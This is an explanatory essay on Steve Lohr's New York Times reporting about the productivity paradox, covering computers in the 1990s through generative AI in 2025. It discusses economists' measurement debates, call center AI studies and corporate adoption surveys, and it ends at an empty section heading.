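# Steve Lohr's reporting on AI and the productivity paradox

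## The productivity paradox in Lohr's reports of 1999 and 2016

The productivity paradox is a pattern in which heavy investment in a new technology brings no matching rise in measured productivity. Economists began arguing about it in the 1980s, when computers were spreading through American offices and productivity was growing slowly. The debate faded when productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, then returned after growth slowed again around 2004. Steve Lohr, a reporter at The New York Times, has covered the paradox since the 1990s, including during the current spending on artificial intelligence.

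Lohr has covered technology, business and economics since the early 1990s. Before that, he was a foreign correspondent for a decade, in Tokyo, Manila and London according to his biography on Edge. His Simon & Schuster profile lists two books: *Go To*, a history of computer programming, and *Data-ism*, on the business of very large data sets. He was on the Times team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2013 for articles on Apple and other technology companies. The claims in his articles on productivity mostly come from the economists, doctors and executives he interviewed.

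### Productivity and Solow's remark

Labor productivity is the value of goods and services produced per hour worked. Small differences in its growth rate matter because they compound. An economy that produces $100 of output per hour worked will produce about $110 after ten years of 1% annual growth, and about $134 after ten years of 3% annual growth.

Workers can produce more per hour simply because they have more equipment. To separate that effect from everything else, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth left over after they have accounted for growth in labor and capital:

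TFP growth = output growth − (labor's share × growth in labor) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Suppose hours worked stay flat, the stock of equipment grows 6%, capital's share is one third, and output grows 3%. Labor productivity has risen 3%. The extra equipment accounts for 2 percentage points of that, which leaves TFP growth of 1%.

In 1987 Robert Solow, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote in The New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In the sentence before it, he wrote that everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan. *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, reprints that earlier sentence in a footnote.

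In the slowdown Solow had in mind, US labor productivity growth fell from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% after 1973, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. These figures come from *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998), which reviews seven explanations then in circulation. Triplett thought Solow must have meant TFP, which can stay flat while labor productivity rises. A company that buys computers because they have become cheaper will raise its output per hour, but its TFP won't change if the computers add only enough output to cover their cost.

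One of the seven explanations was that computers made up too little of the capital stock, around 2% or less, to contribute much to economic growth. Even very fast growth in computing added only about 0.2 percentage points a year, or 0.3 or 0.4 with a higher assumed return on computers. The economist Zvi Griliches went further and rejected the connection Solow had drawn between computers and the productivity slowdown, which Griliches considered a real but separate problem.

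### The 1999 article: skeptics reconsider

In his April 1999 article "Computer Age Gains Respect of Economists", Lohr wrote that most leading economists had doubted the transforming power of information technology for more than a decade, in a passage excerpted by the news site Linux Today. Now even well-known skeptics, including Solow, were having second thoughts. Productivity had grown about 2% a year for three years, roughly double the pace from 1973 to 1995.

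The timing impressed economists as much as the rate. Productivity usually jumps early in a recovery, when business picks up before companies hire, and then slows as they add workers. But it surged in the second half of 1998, after eight years of expansion. Lohr wrote that the evidence was starting to suggest that the long investment in computers and communications was finally raising productivity.

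The economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage on a mailing list that spring and asked readers to predict whether this was a blip or the start of a trend, and what growth would average from 2000 to 2005 and from 2005 to 2010. It turned out to be something in between. Syverson (2016) calculated in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* that labor productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 through 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015.

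Lohr's cautious answer holds up. Syverson cites research that attributes the decade of faster productivity growth to the production and use of information technology. The later figures are higher than those available in 1999 (growth for 1974–94 is now estimated at about 1.5%), probably in part because US statisticians began counting software as investment that year. But growth did nearly double, as Lohr had reported.

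Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was among the skeptics who had not changed their minds by 2000. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions*, he accepted that productivity had revived strongly but doubted that the internet ranked with electricity or motor transport.

### The 2016 article: a doctor in Tennessee

Lohr returned to the subject in June 2016 with "Why the Economic Payoff From Technology Is So Elusive", which the Taipei Times reprinted. Productivity growth from 2011 to 2015 had been the slowest since the five years ending in 1982. Technology spending had risen 54% over a decade, to $727 billion in 2015, and most of the buyers were companies trying to become more productive.

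His main example was medicine. A 2009 federal law offered $44,000 to each physician who moved from paper to electronic health records, and total payments had reached $32 billion by 2016. The payments increased adoption, with the share of hospitals that had electronic records rising from 9% to 75% between 2008 and 2014, and the share of doctors' offices from 17% to 51%. But Ashish Jha, a Harvard professor of public health, told Lohr there was little evidence so far of much effect on quality or costs.

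Peter Sutherland, a family physician in Morristown, Tennessee, belonged to Healthstar, a group of 50 doctors with 350 employees and 10 clinics. The group began using online software from Athena Health in 2012, first for billing and then for patient records, and paid Athena a little under 5% of its revenue. Sutherland didn't want a screen between himself and his patients, so he carried a tablet. He typed slowly, so he used voice recognition, and for six months he stayed up until midnight most nights training the software to transcribe him. Government reporting rules added many data fields to fill in, and he saw fewer patients.

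Four years later, his income and the group's revenue were both about 8% lower, though each had risen by nearly 3% in the last of those years. "I'm working harder and getting a little less," he told Lohr. He also thought he had become a better doctor. "My patients are better served," he said. He could look up dangerous drug interactions during a visit, or draw a chart to show a diabetic patient how treatment was going.

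Productivity statistics would capture only part of this. They would show lower output per hour, because the practice had fewer visits and less revenue from the same or longer hours, but they would not count safer prescriptions. The 3% recovery could mean that the practice was finally learning to use its software, or it could mean nothing, since it covers one year at one practice. The reporting rules also make it hard to tell how much of the lost time was due to the technology. David Brailer, who had coordinated health technology policy under George W. Bush, told Lohr that people were confusing automating information with changing how the work gets done, and that very little had gone into changing the work.

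Lohr used research from the consulting firm McKinsey to suggest that much of the economy was in the same position. His article, as printed in the Taipei Times, said that only 18% of the US economy was living up to its "digital potential". McKinsey Global Institute's *Digital America* reports something slightly different, that the economy as a whole reaches 18% of its potential, defined as the highest levels of use in the leading sectors across a range of measures. The figure therefore doesn't show how many industries have caught up. It also measures the use of technology, so Sutherland's practice would have raised the score in the same years that its revenue fell.

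### Three explanations

Lohr's article sets out three explanations for the weak numbers. Gordon argues that digital inventions are weaker than earlier ones such as electricity, cars and antibiotics. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then at MIT, argue that the gains are delayed because people and institutions take years to learn to use a new technology well. The third explanation is that the gains have already happened but official statistics miss them. Lohr gives this explanation two sentences, the second of which mentions a new study that casts doubt on it.

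The mismeasurement explanation is plausible, and if it were right, there would be no slowdown for the other two to explain. To compare output across years, statisticians divide the value of what companies sold by a price index. If a laptop costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, and the index doesn't account for the improvement, then measured real output and productivity are too low. Free services are even harder to measure. A person may spend an hour a day on Facebook and pay nothing, so that hour adds almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP).

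These measurement problems also existed before 2004, so they can explain a slowdown only if the errors grew. Mobile phones and video recorders, for example, entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen about 80%.

### Syverson's four tests

Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be going unmeasured to explain the slowdown. Had productivity kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, GDP in late 2015 would have been about 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person. He chose a method that would keep this estimate low. He then looked for this missing output in four places.

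He first looked at other countries, because if uncounted digital gains were the cause, the slowdown should be worst in the most digital economies. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 rich countries with usable data (Spain was the exception), from an average of 2.6% a year to 1.4%. The size of the fall was unrelated to the share of households with broadband or to technology industries' share of the economy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the broadband comparison covered only 25 countries. Its margin of error is so wide that a 40-point difference in access could still go with more than half a point of extra slowdown.

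The second test, the most direct, uses several economists' estimates of the internet's consumer surplus, meaning what the internet is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. Updated to 2015, most of these estimates fell between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. A method from Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow gives a far higher figure because it also counts the value of the time people spend online. Syverson applied it with generous assumptions, treating 10.8 hours of every person's day as leisure worth $21.90 an hour, and got $842 billion of value added since 2004, which is still under a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

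Next he examined the industries that would have produced the missing output. Electronics manufacturing, computer services and the whole information sector, from software to telephone companies, made up 7.7% of GDP in 2004. Their measured real output rose 64% by 2015. To fill the gap, it would have had to grow almost fivefold, and output per worker would have had to rise 363%. The fastest productivity growth of any major sector during the boom of 1995–2004 was 83%, in durable goods manufacturing.

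The last test compares two measures of the economy, total spending and total income. If companies were paying workers to make products that they then gave away, the wages would appear in total income but the products would be missing from total spending. Income did exceed spending after 2004, by about 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and the growing part of income was profits, while labor's share fell.

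### Correcting the price data

In the study Lohr had mentioned, *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf instead corrected the official data and recalculated productivity. Byrne worked at the Federal Reserve Board, Fernald at the San Francisco Fed and Reinsdorf at the International Monetary Fund.

They found plenty of error, and the error for computers had grown. The official price index for computers and related equipment fell 8 percentage points a year too slowly between 1995 and 2004, and 12 points too slowly from 2004 to 2014. But more of the machines were now imported, and domestic production of computers and communications equipment shrank from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. GDP counts only what a country makes itself, so a larger error in the price of a mostly imported product distorted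 the productivity figures less.

Byrne and colleagues also adjusted the prices of software and specialized equipment, and added intangible investment that the national accounts leave out, such as spending on training and reorganization. The corrections raised growth in both periods, and raised it more in the earlier one:

| US business sector, labor productivity growth (% a year) | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown (points) |
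|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Corrections | +0.49 | +0.18 | +0.31 |
| Corrected | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

Smaller adjustments for internet quality, online shopping, globalization and shale drilling reduce the slowdown by about 0.2 points, leaving it slightly larger than published. The slowdown in TFP, about 1.25 points, hardly changes. If investment was undercounted, both output and capital were too, and the two errors roughly cancel.

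They excluded free services from these figures on principle, arguing that watching videos at home, like playing soccer with one's children, is valuable to people but isn't market output. For readers who disagree, they cited an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh that would add about 0.3 points a year to growth, against a slowdown of about 1.75 points. Even Gordon, the leading pessimist, called this too dismissive in a comment printed with the study and put the value nearer 0.6 points, which is still only a third of the slowdown. David Romer, by contrast, objected that earlier inventions had also brought uncounted benefits, so only an increase in such benefits could offset the slowdown.

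### What the tests leave open

Both studies are much stronger on digital products than on services. Syverson described his results as suggestive and accepted that measurement might have worsened for particular products. In his second and third tests, he looked for the missing value in internet access and the technology industries, so neither test would capture the benefit of a better-informed doctor in Tennessee. Martin Baily, who had believed in mismeasurement until he read Byrne and colleagues, warned in his comment that the statistics miss improvements in the quality of hospital care. He took it as a red flag that measured TFP in services as a whole had not grown between 1987 and 2013.

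This gap in the statistics is serious, but mismeasurement probably still doesn't explain the slowdown. Productivity growth also slowed in retailing, wholesaling and manufacturing, where measurement is comparatively good. The economy's shift toward services made almost no difference either. When Byrne and colleagues held each industry's weight at its 1987 level, they found nearly the same slowdown. Hidden gains in medicine would matter only if they had accelerated sharply after 2004, and Jha had found little sign of them when looking directly at the quality of care.

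Software is another weak point in the price data. By 2004–14, about 68% of technology investment was going into software and specialized equipment, whose prices are the hardest to track. Byrne and colleagues tested the effect of assuming that software prices had fallen 5% a year faster than the official index since 2004, with no such error before then. This assumption added only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

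With mismeasurement reduced to a minor role, the remaining explanations are weaker inventions and delay, and neither study can show which is right. Byrne and colleagues thought the years from 1995 to 2004 looked like a one-time increase in the level of productivity. They added that cloud computing or smartphones might yet bring another wave of gains, but that nobody had seen one so far.

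## The 2022 article: two economists and the call centers

In May 2022 Lohr returned to the question in "Why Isn't New Technology Making Us More Productive?", which focused on the two remaining explanations. Gordon argued that recent inventions were weaker than earlier ones, while Brynjolfsson, who had moved from MIT to Stanford, argued that the gains were delayed. The article appeared six months before ChatGPT, and the AI it described was software that companies were buying at the time to recognize speech, answer routine questions and suggest replies to call center workers.

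Corporate America had long assumed that cloud computing and AI would make companies much more productive, but Lohr reported that this hadn't happened yet. Labor productivity had grown about 1% a year since the pandemic began, roughly its pace in the decade before, compared with more than 3% a year from 1996 to 2004. Some economists had hoped that the rush to digital tools during the pandemic would end the slump, but productivity fell sharply in the first quarter of 2022. Lohr noted that quarterly figures are volatile, but growth over several years can make a large difference to incomes. He quoted a McKinsey estimate that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would add $3,500 to income per person by 2024.

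### Gordon's ranking of inventions

Gordon told Lohr that AI was mainly a technology for recognizing patterns in huge collections of words, images and numbers. He called its feats "impressive but not transformational" compared with electricity and the internal combustion engine.

He had been making this comparison for more than twenty years. In his 2000 paper on the "new economy", he grouped the great inventions of the late 19th century into five clusters: electricity, the combustion engine, chemicals and petroleum, communications and entertainment, and running water with indoor plumbing. These changed how people traveled, lit their homes, washed, ate and worked. Computers mostly changed how people handle information, which is a much smaller part of life.

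Gordon also thought computers had diminishing returns. A first word processor spares a secretary from retyping a whole page to fix one error, but a machine a hundred times faster saves her very little more time. And he argued that much spending on the internet moved business between companies without adding to it. A bookstore chain that built a website to defend itself against Amazon might keep some customers without increasing total book sales.

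In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon put numbers to the ranking. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, about 1% a year in the boom of 1994–2004, and 0.4% a year in the decade after that. These figures fit his argument but can't prove it, because TFP is a residual and doesn't show how much each invention contributed. His forecasting record is mixed. In 2000 he thought the computer's greatest contributions were already in the past, but fast growth continued for four more years before it halved, much as he would have expected.

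Gordon's description of AI as "pattern recognition" has aged badly. It may still be a fair account of how AI systems work inside, but it's a poor guide to what they can do. They now write working software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. The economic half of his argument doesn't depend on that description, and he has kept to it. Asked about ChatGPT on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 360*, he divided the economy into three groups of workers and said he expected a "fairly minor" effect on the group that produces goods in mines, farms and factories. In March 2025 he told Marketplace (2025) that AI would raise productivity but was "not going to be a revolution". He said smartphones and apps were minor compared with having trucks instead of horses.

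Gordon's case now rests on how much of the economy AI can reach. But AI could reach factories and farms indirectly, by helping people invent better materials, machines and drugs. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board judged that AI appears to meet all three conditions, though they found that its effect on national productivity had been small so far. Gordon could still be right, since a technology can be general-purpose and matter less than electricity did.

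### Brynjolfsson and the long wait for electricity

Brynjolfsson admitted to Lohr that he was somewhat disappointed not to see a pickup in productivity yet, but he was sure it was coming. In a McKinsey interview, *Technology alone is never enough for true productivity*, he recalled that Solow had asked him in the 1980s to look into the paradox.

Lohr gave two precedents for a long delay in productivity gains. Electric motors appeared in the 1880s but brought no visible gains until the 1920s, when factories had reorganized around them. Personal computers took off in the 1980s, but productivity surged only in the second half of the 1990s, when the machines were cheaper, more powerful and connected to the internet.

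The economic historian Paul David explained the first of these delays in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. When electricity came, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor, because the owner could then put machines in the order the work required, in a cheaper one-story building. That required a new factory, and few owners would tear down a working one to build it.

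Brynjolfsson expects AI to follow the same course. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he asks readers to imagine that Jeff Bezos had merely put robot cashiers into existing bookstores, which would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead changed how people find, judge and buy books. Brynjolfsson adds that for every dollar companies spend on machine learning, they may need to spend nine more on intangible human capital, such as workers' skills.

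He also preferred delay to other explanations for the paradox. A brief he wrote with colleagues for the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future considered four: delay, mismeasurement, inventions that fall short of their promise, and technology that pays off for the companies that own it while they mostly compete for existing business. The last is close to Gordon's point about the bookstores.

### The productivity J-curve

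Delay alone would keep productivity growth low for a while. According to the productivity J-curve, a theory Brynjolfsson developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, measured productivity can also drop below the true figure during the wait and then rise too fast. The cause is intangible investment. Statisticians count a new warehouse as output, but when a company's staff spend a year redesigning how orders move through the building, statisticians count the hours and mostly leave out what those hours produced.

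Suppose a firm of 100 workers makes 100 units a year. In the second year, ten workers stop making units and redesign the work, so counted output falls to 90. In the third year, all 100 workers make units again and, thanks to the redesign, produce 115. If the redesign is worth as much as the output given up for it, its value is ten units.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
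| Units counted in the statistics | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Redesign work, valued at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| True output per worker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Measured growth | – | −10% | +28% |
| True growth | – | 0% | +15% |

In the second year, the firm's productivity appears to fall 10%, although its workers produce as much value as before. In the third, it appears to rise 28%, because the increase to 115 units is calculated from the artificially low 90. The true gain is 15%. The two errors cancel over both years, so measured labor productivity ends at the correct level.

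TFP is still too high even then. The redesign is now a kind of capital that, like a machine, helps make the 115 units. If the firm had bought a machine whose use was worth 4 units a year, statisticians would subtract those 4 units before calculating TFP, leaving a gain of about 11%. They subtract nothing for the redesign, so TFP seems to have risen by the full 15%.

A rebound in measured productivity doesn't by itself show that the investment worked. If the redesign in the example had failed completely and the firm had gone back to making 100 units, measured productivity would still have risen 11% in the third year, from 90 to 100.

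Intangible investment distorts a whole economy's measured growth when the investment is growing. If a tenth of all workers were always redesigning something, measured output would be too low by about the same proportion every year, so its growth rate would be about right. The J-curve appears when companies sharply increase such work and later ease off. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangibles tied to computer hardware and software would put the level of US TFP 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017, a gap that had built up over many years.

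### Can a delay excuse anything?

The main objection to Brynjolfsson's case is that no evidence seems able to count against it, since a rise in productivity can be read as AI working and a fall as companies investing in the future. The historical precedents also leave a wide range of possible dates. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, a wait as long as the personal computer's, about 15 years, would bring the gains around 2027, while a wait as long as the electric motor's would bring them around 2052. Counting from ChatGPT's release adds ten years to both dates. The precedents also leave out technologies that companies waited for in vain.

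Brynjolfsson's side can reasonably reply that the J-curve is testable before the gains arrive. If it is right, companies should be spending heavily on training and reorganization, and investors should value them at more than their buildings and equipment are worth. Companies that reorganize should do better than those that only buy the software. Brynjolfsson has also bet Gordon that growth will pick up by the end of 2029.

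In one such check, Byrne and colleagues added uncounted training and reorganization to the data for 2004–14, and the productivity slowdown didn't shrink. Hidden investment therefore seems a poor explanation for the decade of weak productivity growth before Lohr's 2016 article. It could still matter for AI, where spending started later and has grown much faster, but that needs separate evidence. The earlier delays show only that AI's productivity gains might come late.

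### Anthem and CarMax

Lohr looked for early signs of a payoff inside companies, and found his two best examples in customer service.

Anthem, a health insurer now called Elevance Health, was handling about 75% of customer questions through its website, app and speech recognition software, up from about 30% three years earlier. It kept its call center staff but trained many of them to solve a caller's whole problem in one call. It also stopped judging them mainly by how quickly they finished calls and began to look at problems solved and customer satisfaction. The executive in charge of Anthem's digital platforms told Lohr that agents were 30 to 40% more productive by these broader measures.

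Anthem had good reason to change how it measured its agents' work. Once software answers the easy questions, the remaining calls are harder and take longer, so agents judged by speed would seem to be getting worse at their jobs. But the change makes the 30–40% figure hard to interpret. Within a few years, Anthem had altered the software, the training, the mix of calls and the definition of good work, and Lohr's article doesn't say how the company combined the new measures into one percentage. The figure is best treated as a manager's estimate of the effect of the whole reorganization. It is weak evidence about the effect of AI alone, though Brynjolfsson thinks companies need this kind of reorganization.

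CarMax, the used-car seller, had begun a narrower trial in December 2021. Agents who chat with customers by text used software from Cresta, a start-up, that suggested answers during the conversation. A CarMax executive reported improvements of about 10% in response time, chat length and the share of chats that led to a sale. This is a smaller claim, on measures the company didn't redefine, so it deserves more trust. CarMax evidently found the software worth keeping, since Cresta still named it as a customer in a 2024 press release. But Lohr's article gives no comparison group for either company, so some of the improvement may have come from agents gaining experience or customers asking different questions.

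### A controlled study of the same kind of software

Better evidence arrived within a year. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), first circulated in April 2023, studied 5,172 customer support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The paper names neither the company nor the supplier of the assistant. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It was built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, before Lohr wrote his article.

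The company couldn't give everyone the assistant at once. Two trainers ran small three-hour sessions, the budget was limited, and managers sent members of the same team at different times so that service wouldn't suffer. This let the economists take the change in each agent's performance after training and subtract the change over the same months among agents who didn't have the assistant yet. They also accounted for agents improving with experience.

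These adjustments greatly reduced the estimated gain. In the raw data, agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never received it solved 1.7, a gap of 47%. But the agents who got the assistant had been better to begin with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain at 24% after adjusting only for the month and the office, and at 15% once they compared each agent with his or her own earlier record and accounted for experience. Anthem's 30–40% figure includes none of these adjustments.

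Agents gained mostly by finishing chats faster and handling more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and customer satisfaction hardly moved. The average hides wide differences between workers:

- The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour.
- The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and their solution rates and customer ratings slipped a little.
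- Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents without it who had more than six months.

This is probably because the supplier gave extra weight to chats by the company's best agents when it trained the software. Novices learned those agents' methods from the assistant, while experts had little to learn from it. Some of the learning lasted. When the software crashed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, although crashes were rare and the estimates are rough.

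The study's main weakness is that managers, not chance, decided who got the assistant first. The economists checked this by using the date when the software first reached an agent's team, and still found gains. A small randomized pilot with about 50 workers also suggested gains. A later and much larger experiment is more convincing on this point. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats got shorter and customers rated them more highly, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents again gained the most. The best agents did worse on both customer ratings and repeat contacts, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

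The call center results fit Brynjolfsson's optimism better than they fit his J-curve. He told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that new technology usually causes a dip while companies retrain people and change how they work, but here "we did not see a lull". That is probably because the company changed so little. Agents attended one three-hour session and went back to the same job with a helpful window on the screen. In David's terms, the company had put a new motor on the old shafts. The 15% gain came quickly, but it doesn't show how much a redesigned call center would produce or how long the redesign would take.

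### From one job to the national figures

Even a reliable 15% gain can be too small to notice in the national statistics, mainly because any single job is a small part of the economy. Suppose customer service agents account for 2% of all hours worked and every one of them becomes 15% more productive. National productivity would then rise once, by about 0.3%. Spread over five years, that would add 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. The gap between the growth Lohr reported for 2022 and that of the late 1990s was about two points. Many other occupations would need gains of the same size, and in many of them AI helps with only part of the work. Brynjolfsson gives the example of radiologists, who have 26 tasks besides reading scans.

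In this case, much of the gain wouldn't count toward US productivity, because about 89% of the agents worked outside the United States. The extra problems they solved raised output per hour mainly in the Philippines. Americans could benefit from cheaper or better support, but that wouldn't make US workers more productive.

The saved time also has to be put to productive use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the company could answer the same number of questions with 12% fewer hours. If it does so and the workers find other productive jobs, national output per hour rises. If it keeps everyone on the same shifts and customers don't ask more questions, agents have more time between chats and output per hour doesn't change. CarMax's extra sales raise a different problem, because they can make the software worth paying for but add little to national output if the customers would otherwise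 have bought from another dealer.

Finally, most companies have to use a technology before it can change national productivity figures. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found that adoption was growing fast but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

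## The 2025 articles: companies that use generative AI and see little profit

Lohr's earlier articles started from national productivity figures, but his August 2025 article, *Companies are pouring billions into AI. It has yet to pay off*, started from company profits. He wrote that the paradox of the personal computer boom was appearing again with generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Most companies now used it, he wrote, but few could point to any effect on their profits.

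### The surveys behind the article

Lohr's main figures, from McKinsey, were that nearly eight in ten companies used generative AI and just as many reported "no significant bottom-line impact". McKinsey's *The state of AI* describes the underlying survey, an online poll of 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. More than 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect from generative AI on their organization's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of operating profit.

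The report Lohr cited, McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage*, slightly overstated generative AI use at 78%. In that survey, 78% said their organization used AI of some kind, and 71% said it regularly used generative AI. The mistake hardly matters, because generative AI use had reached 79% by mid-2025, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*.

A more serious problem is that a company counts as a user if a single department uses AI regularly. A manufacturer qualifies if its marketing staff regularly draft advertisements with a chatbot, which nobody would expect to noticeably affect the whole company's earnings. McKinsey made a similar point about general-purpose assistants, which save many employees a little time each. Tools built for a particular job could do more, but about 90% of those were still in trials. McKinsey, which sells consulting on such projects, recommended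 rebuilding work around AI agents.

The other survey Lohr cited was conducted by S&P Global, which questioned 1,006 technology and business managers in North America and Europe in late 2024. The managers estimated what percentage of their organization's AI trials were abandoned before the product went into use. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) puts the average at 46%. Lohr used the share of companies that abandoned most of their projects, which was 42%, up from 17% a year earlier. This measure may exaggerate the change, because a company is counted if it drops 51% of its trials but not if it drops 49%.

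Companies were also adopting generative AI faster than they had planned. In the 2023 survey, 47% expected to have it in use within a year, and 60% did. More trials usually produce more failures, so we can't infer much from the 42% figure about whether the surviving projects were worthwhile. Most managers thought they were, and S&P Global (2025) reported in a summary of the same survey that 76% saw a positive effect on revenue growth, down from 81%.

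That result and McKinsey's can both be true because the questions were different. A manager who thinks a chatbot brought in a few extra sales can report a positive effect on revenue to S&P Global and no tangible effect on total earnings to McKinsey. S&P Global also asked about strong effects, and 46% reported none on any of seven objectives, including revenue, costs and customer satisfaction.

### Spending through the "trough of disillusionment"

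Lohr cited a forecast from the research firm IDC that businesses would spend $61.9 billion on generative AI in 2025, 94% more than the year before. He also reported a prediction from Gartner, another research firm, that AI was sliding into a "trough of disillusionment" and would reach the low point in 2026. The phrase comes from Gartner's "hype cycle", in which excitement about a new technology collapses before the technology proves useful.

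In January Gartner (2026) said that AI would be in the trough throughout the year. This is weak confirmation, since Gartner was applying its own label. Even so, in May Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 47% in 2026, to $2.59 trillion. That is about 40 times IDC's figure for 2025, largely because it includes the servers and chips that technology companies buy to supply everyone else. Gartner thought that ordinary businesses were still spending far less than they could.

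### USAA and JPMorgan

USAA, which sells insurance and banking services to military families, had given its 16,000 customer service workers an AI assistant that finds answers to specific questions. The company told Lohr that the workers' response was overwhelmingly positive. It was tracking its AI investments but had not yet calculated the assistant's financial payoff, if any.

USAA's call centers take about 200,000 calls a day. If the assistant shortened each call by 30 seconds, which is a guess, it would save about 1,670 hours a day, equal to some 210 eight-hour shifts, or 1.3% of the service staff. The company would gain financially only if it then needed fewer workers, handled more calls or kept more customers. To measure the actual time saved, USAA would have to compare workers who had the assistant with similar workers who didn't, as the economists in the call center study did.

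JPMorgan Chase blocked ChatGPT on its computers in 2023 for security reasons. By August 2025, about 200,000 of its employees had access to an AI assistant for finding data, answering business questions and writing reports. Roughly half used it regularly, and they reported spending up to four hours less a week on basic office tasks.

Four hours is a tenth of a 40-hour week. Only half the employees with access used the assistant regularly, so the saving is at most 5% of the total hours worked by everyone with access, or 2.5% if regular users saved two hours on average. The employees estimated the savings themselves, and people may be poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

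As with the call center agents, productivity rises only if employees use the saved time to produce something. If they fill it with equally useful work, output per hour rises by slightly more than 5% at best. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, respondents most often said that employees spent the time on entirely new activities, which is encouraging but doesn't show how valuable those activities were.

The bank also had a specialized assistant for its wealth advisers, and said the tool helped them find information and make investment recommendations nearly twice as fast. This is a large gain, but on only part of the job. If these tasks take a fifth of an adviser's week, doubling their speed frees a tenth of the week. The bank told Lohr that the tool was increasing sales, but the article doesn't include a figure.

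Lori Beer, who runs technology at JPMorgan, said she had shut down probably hundreds of AI projects. Many had produced ideas and code that went into other projects. The S&P Global figure counts all abandoned trials alike, but a bank that tries many cheap ideas and drops the weak ones early may be managing AI well.

Andrew McAfee of MIT agreed with Beer. "Innovation is a process of failing fairly regularly," he told Lohr. As Lohr disclosed, McAfee co-founded Workhelix, an AI consulting firm, which benefits when clients believe that AI will eventually pay off and that getting there is difficult. McAfee was making much the same argument about earlier technology in 2016, so this interest probably doesn't explain his view.

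### How productivity can rise without profit

Even a perfect measure of AI's effect on profit would be a poor measure of its effect on productivity. Suppose a firm writes 100 market reports and sells them for $50 each. The work takes 100 hours at $40 an hour, and AI cuts it to 80 hours. What happens to profit depends on the firm's competitors and on the price of the software:

| | Hours | Price per report | Revenue | Wages | Software | Profit | Reports per hour |
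|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $1,000 | 1.00 |
| Free software, same price | 80 | $50 | $5,000 | $3,200 | $0 | $1,800 | 1.25 |
| Free software, rivals force the price down | 80 | $42 | $4,200 | $3,200 | $0 | $1,000 | 1.25 |
| Supplier charges $800, same price | 80 | $50 | $5,000 | $3,200 | $800 | $1,000 | 1.25 |

With AI, workers write 25% more reports an hour in all three cases, but profit rises in only one. Customers get the gain through lower prices when rivals have the same software, and the supplier gets it when it can charge as much as its software saves. Lohr reported that the winners so far were the suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. Profit can also rise without any gain in productivity, as it would if CarMax's extra sales came at the expense of other dealers.

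The answers are also self-reported. McKinsey's respondents had to estimate how much of their company's earnings came from generative AI, and fewer than one in five said their organization tracked clear performance measures for it. If USAA couldn't calculate the payoff from a single tool, many other companies were probably guessing.

The profit surveys are still fairly good evidence against very large gains. Competitors need time to catch up, so a company that used AI to cut its costs sharply should earn more in the meantime. If that had happened at many companies by 2025, more managers would probably have noticed. But the surveys could easily miss a gain of 2% or 3%.

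### The radiologists at the Mayo Clinic

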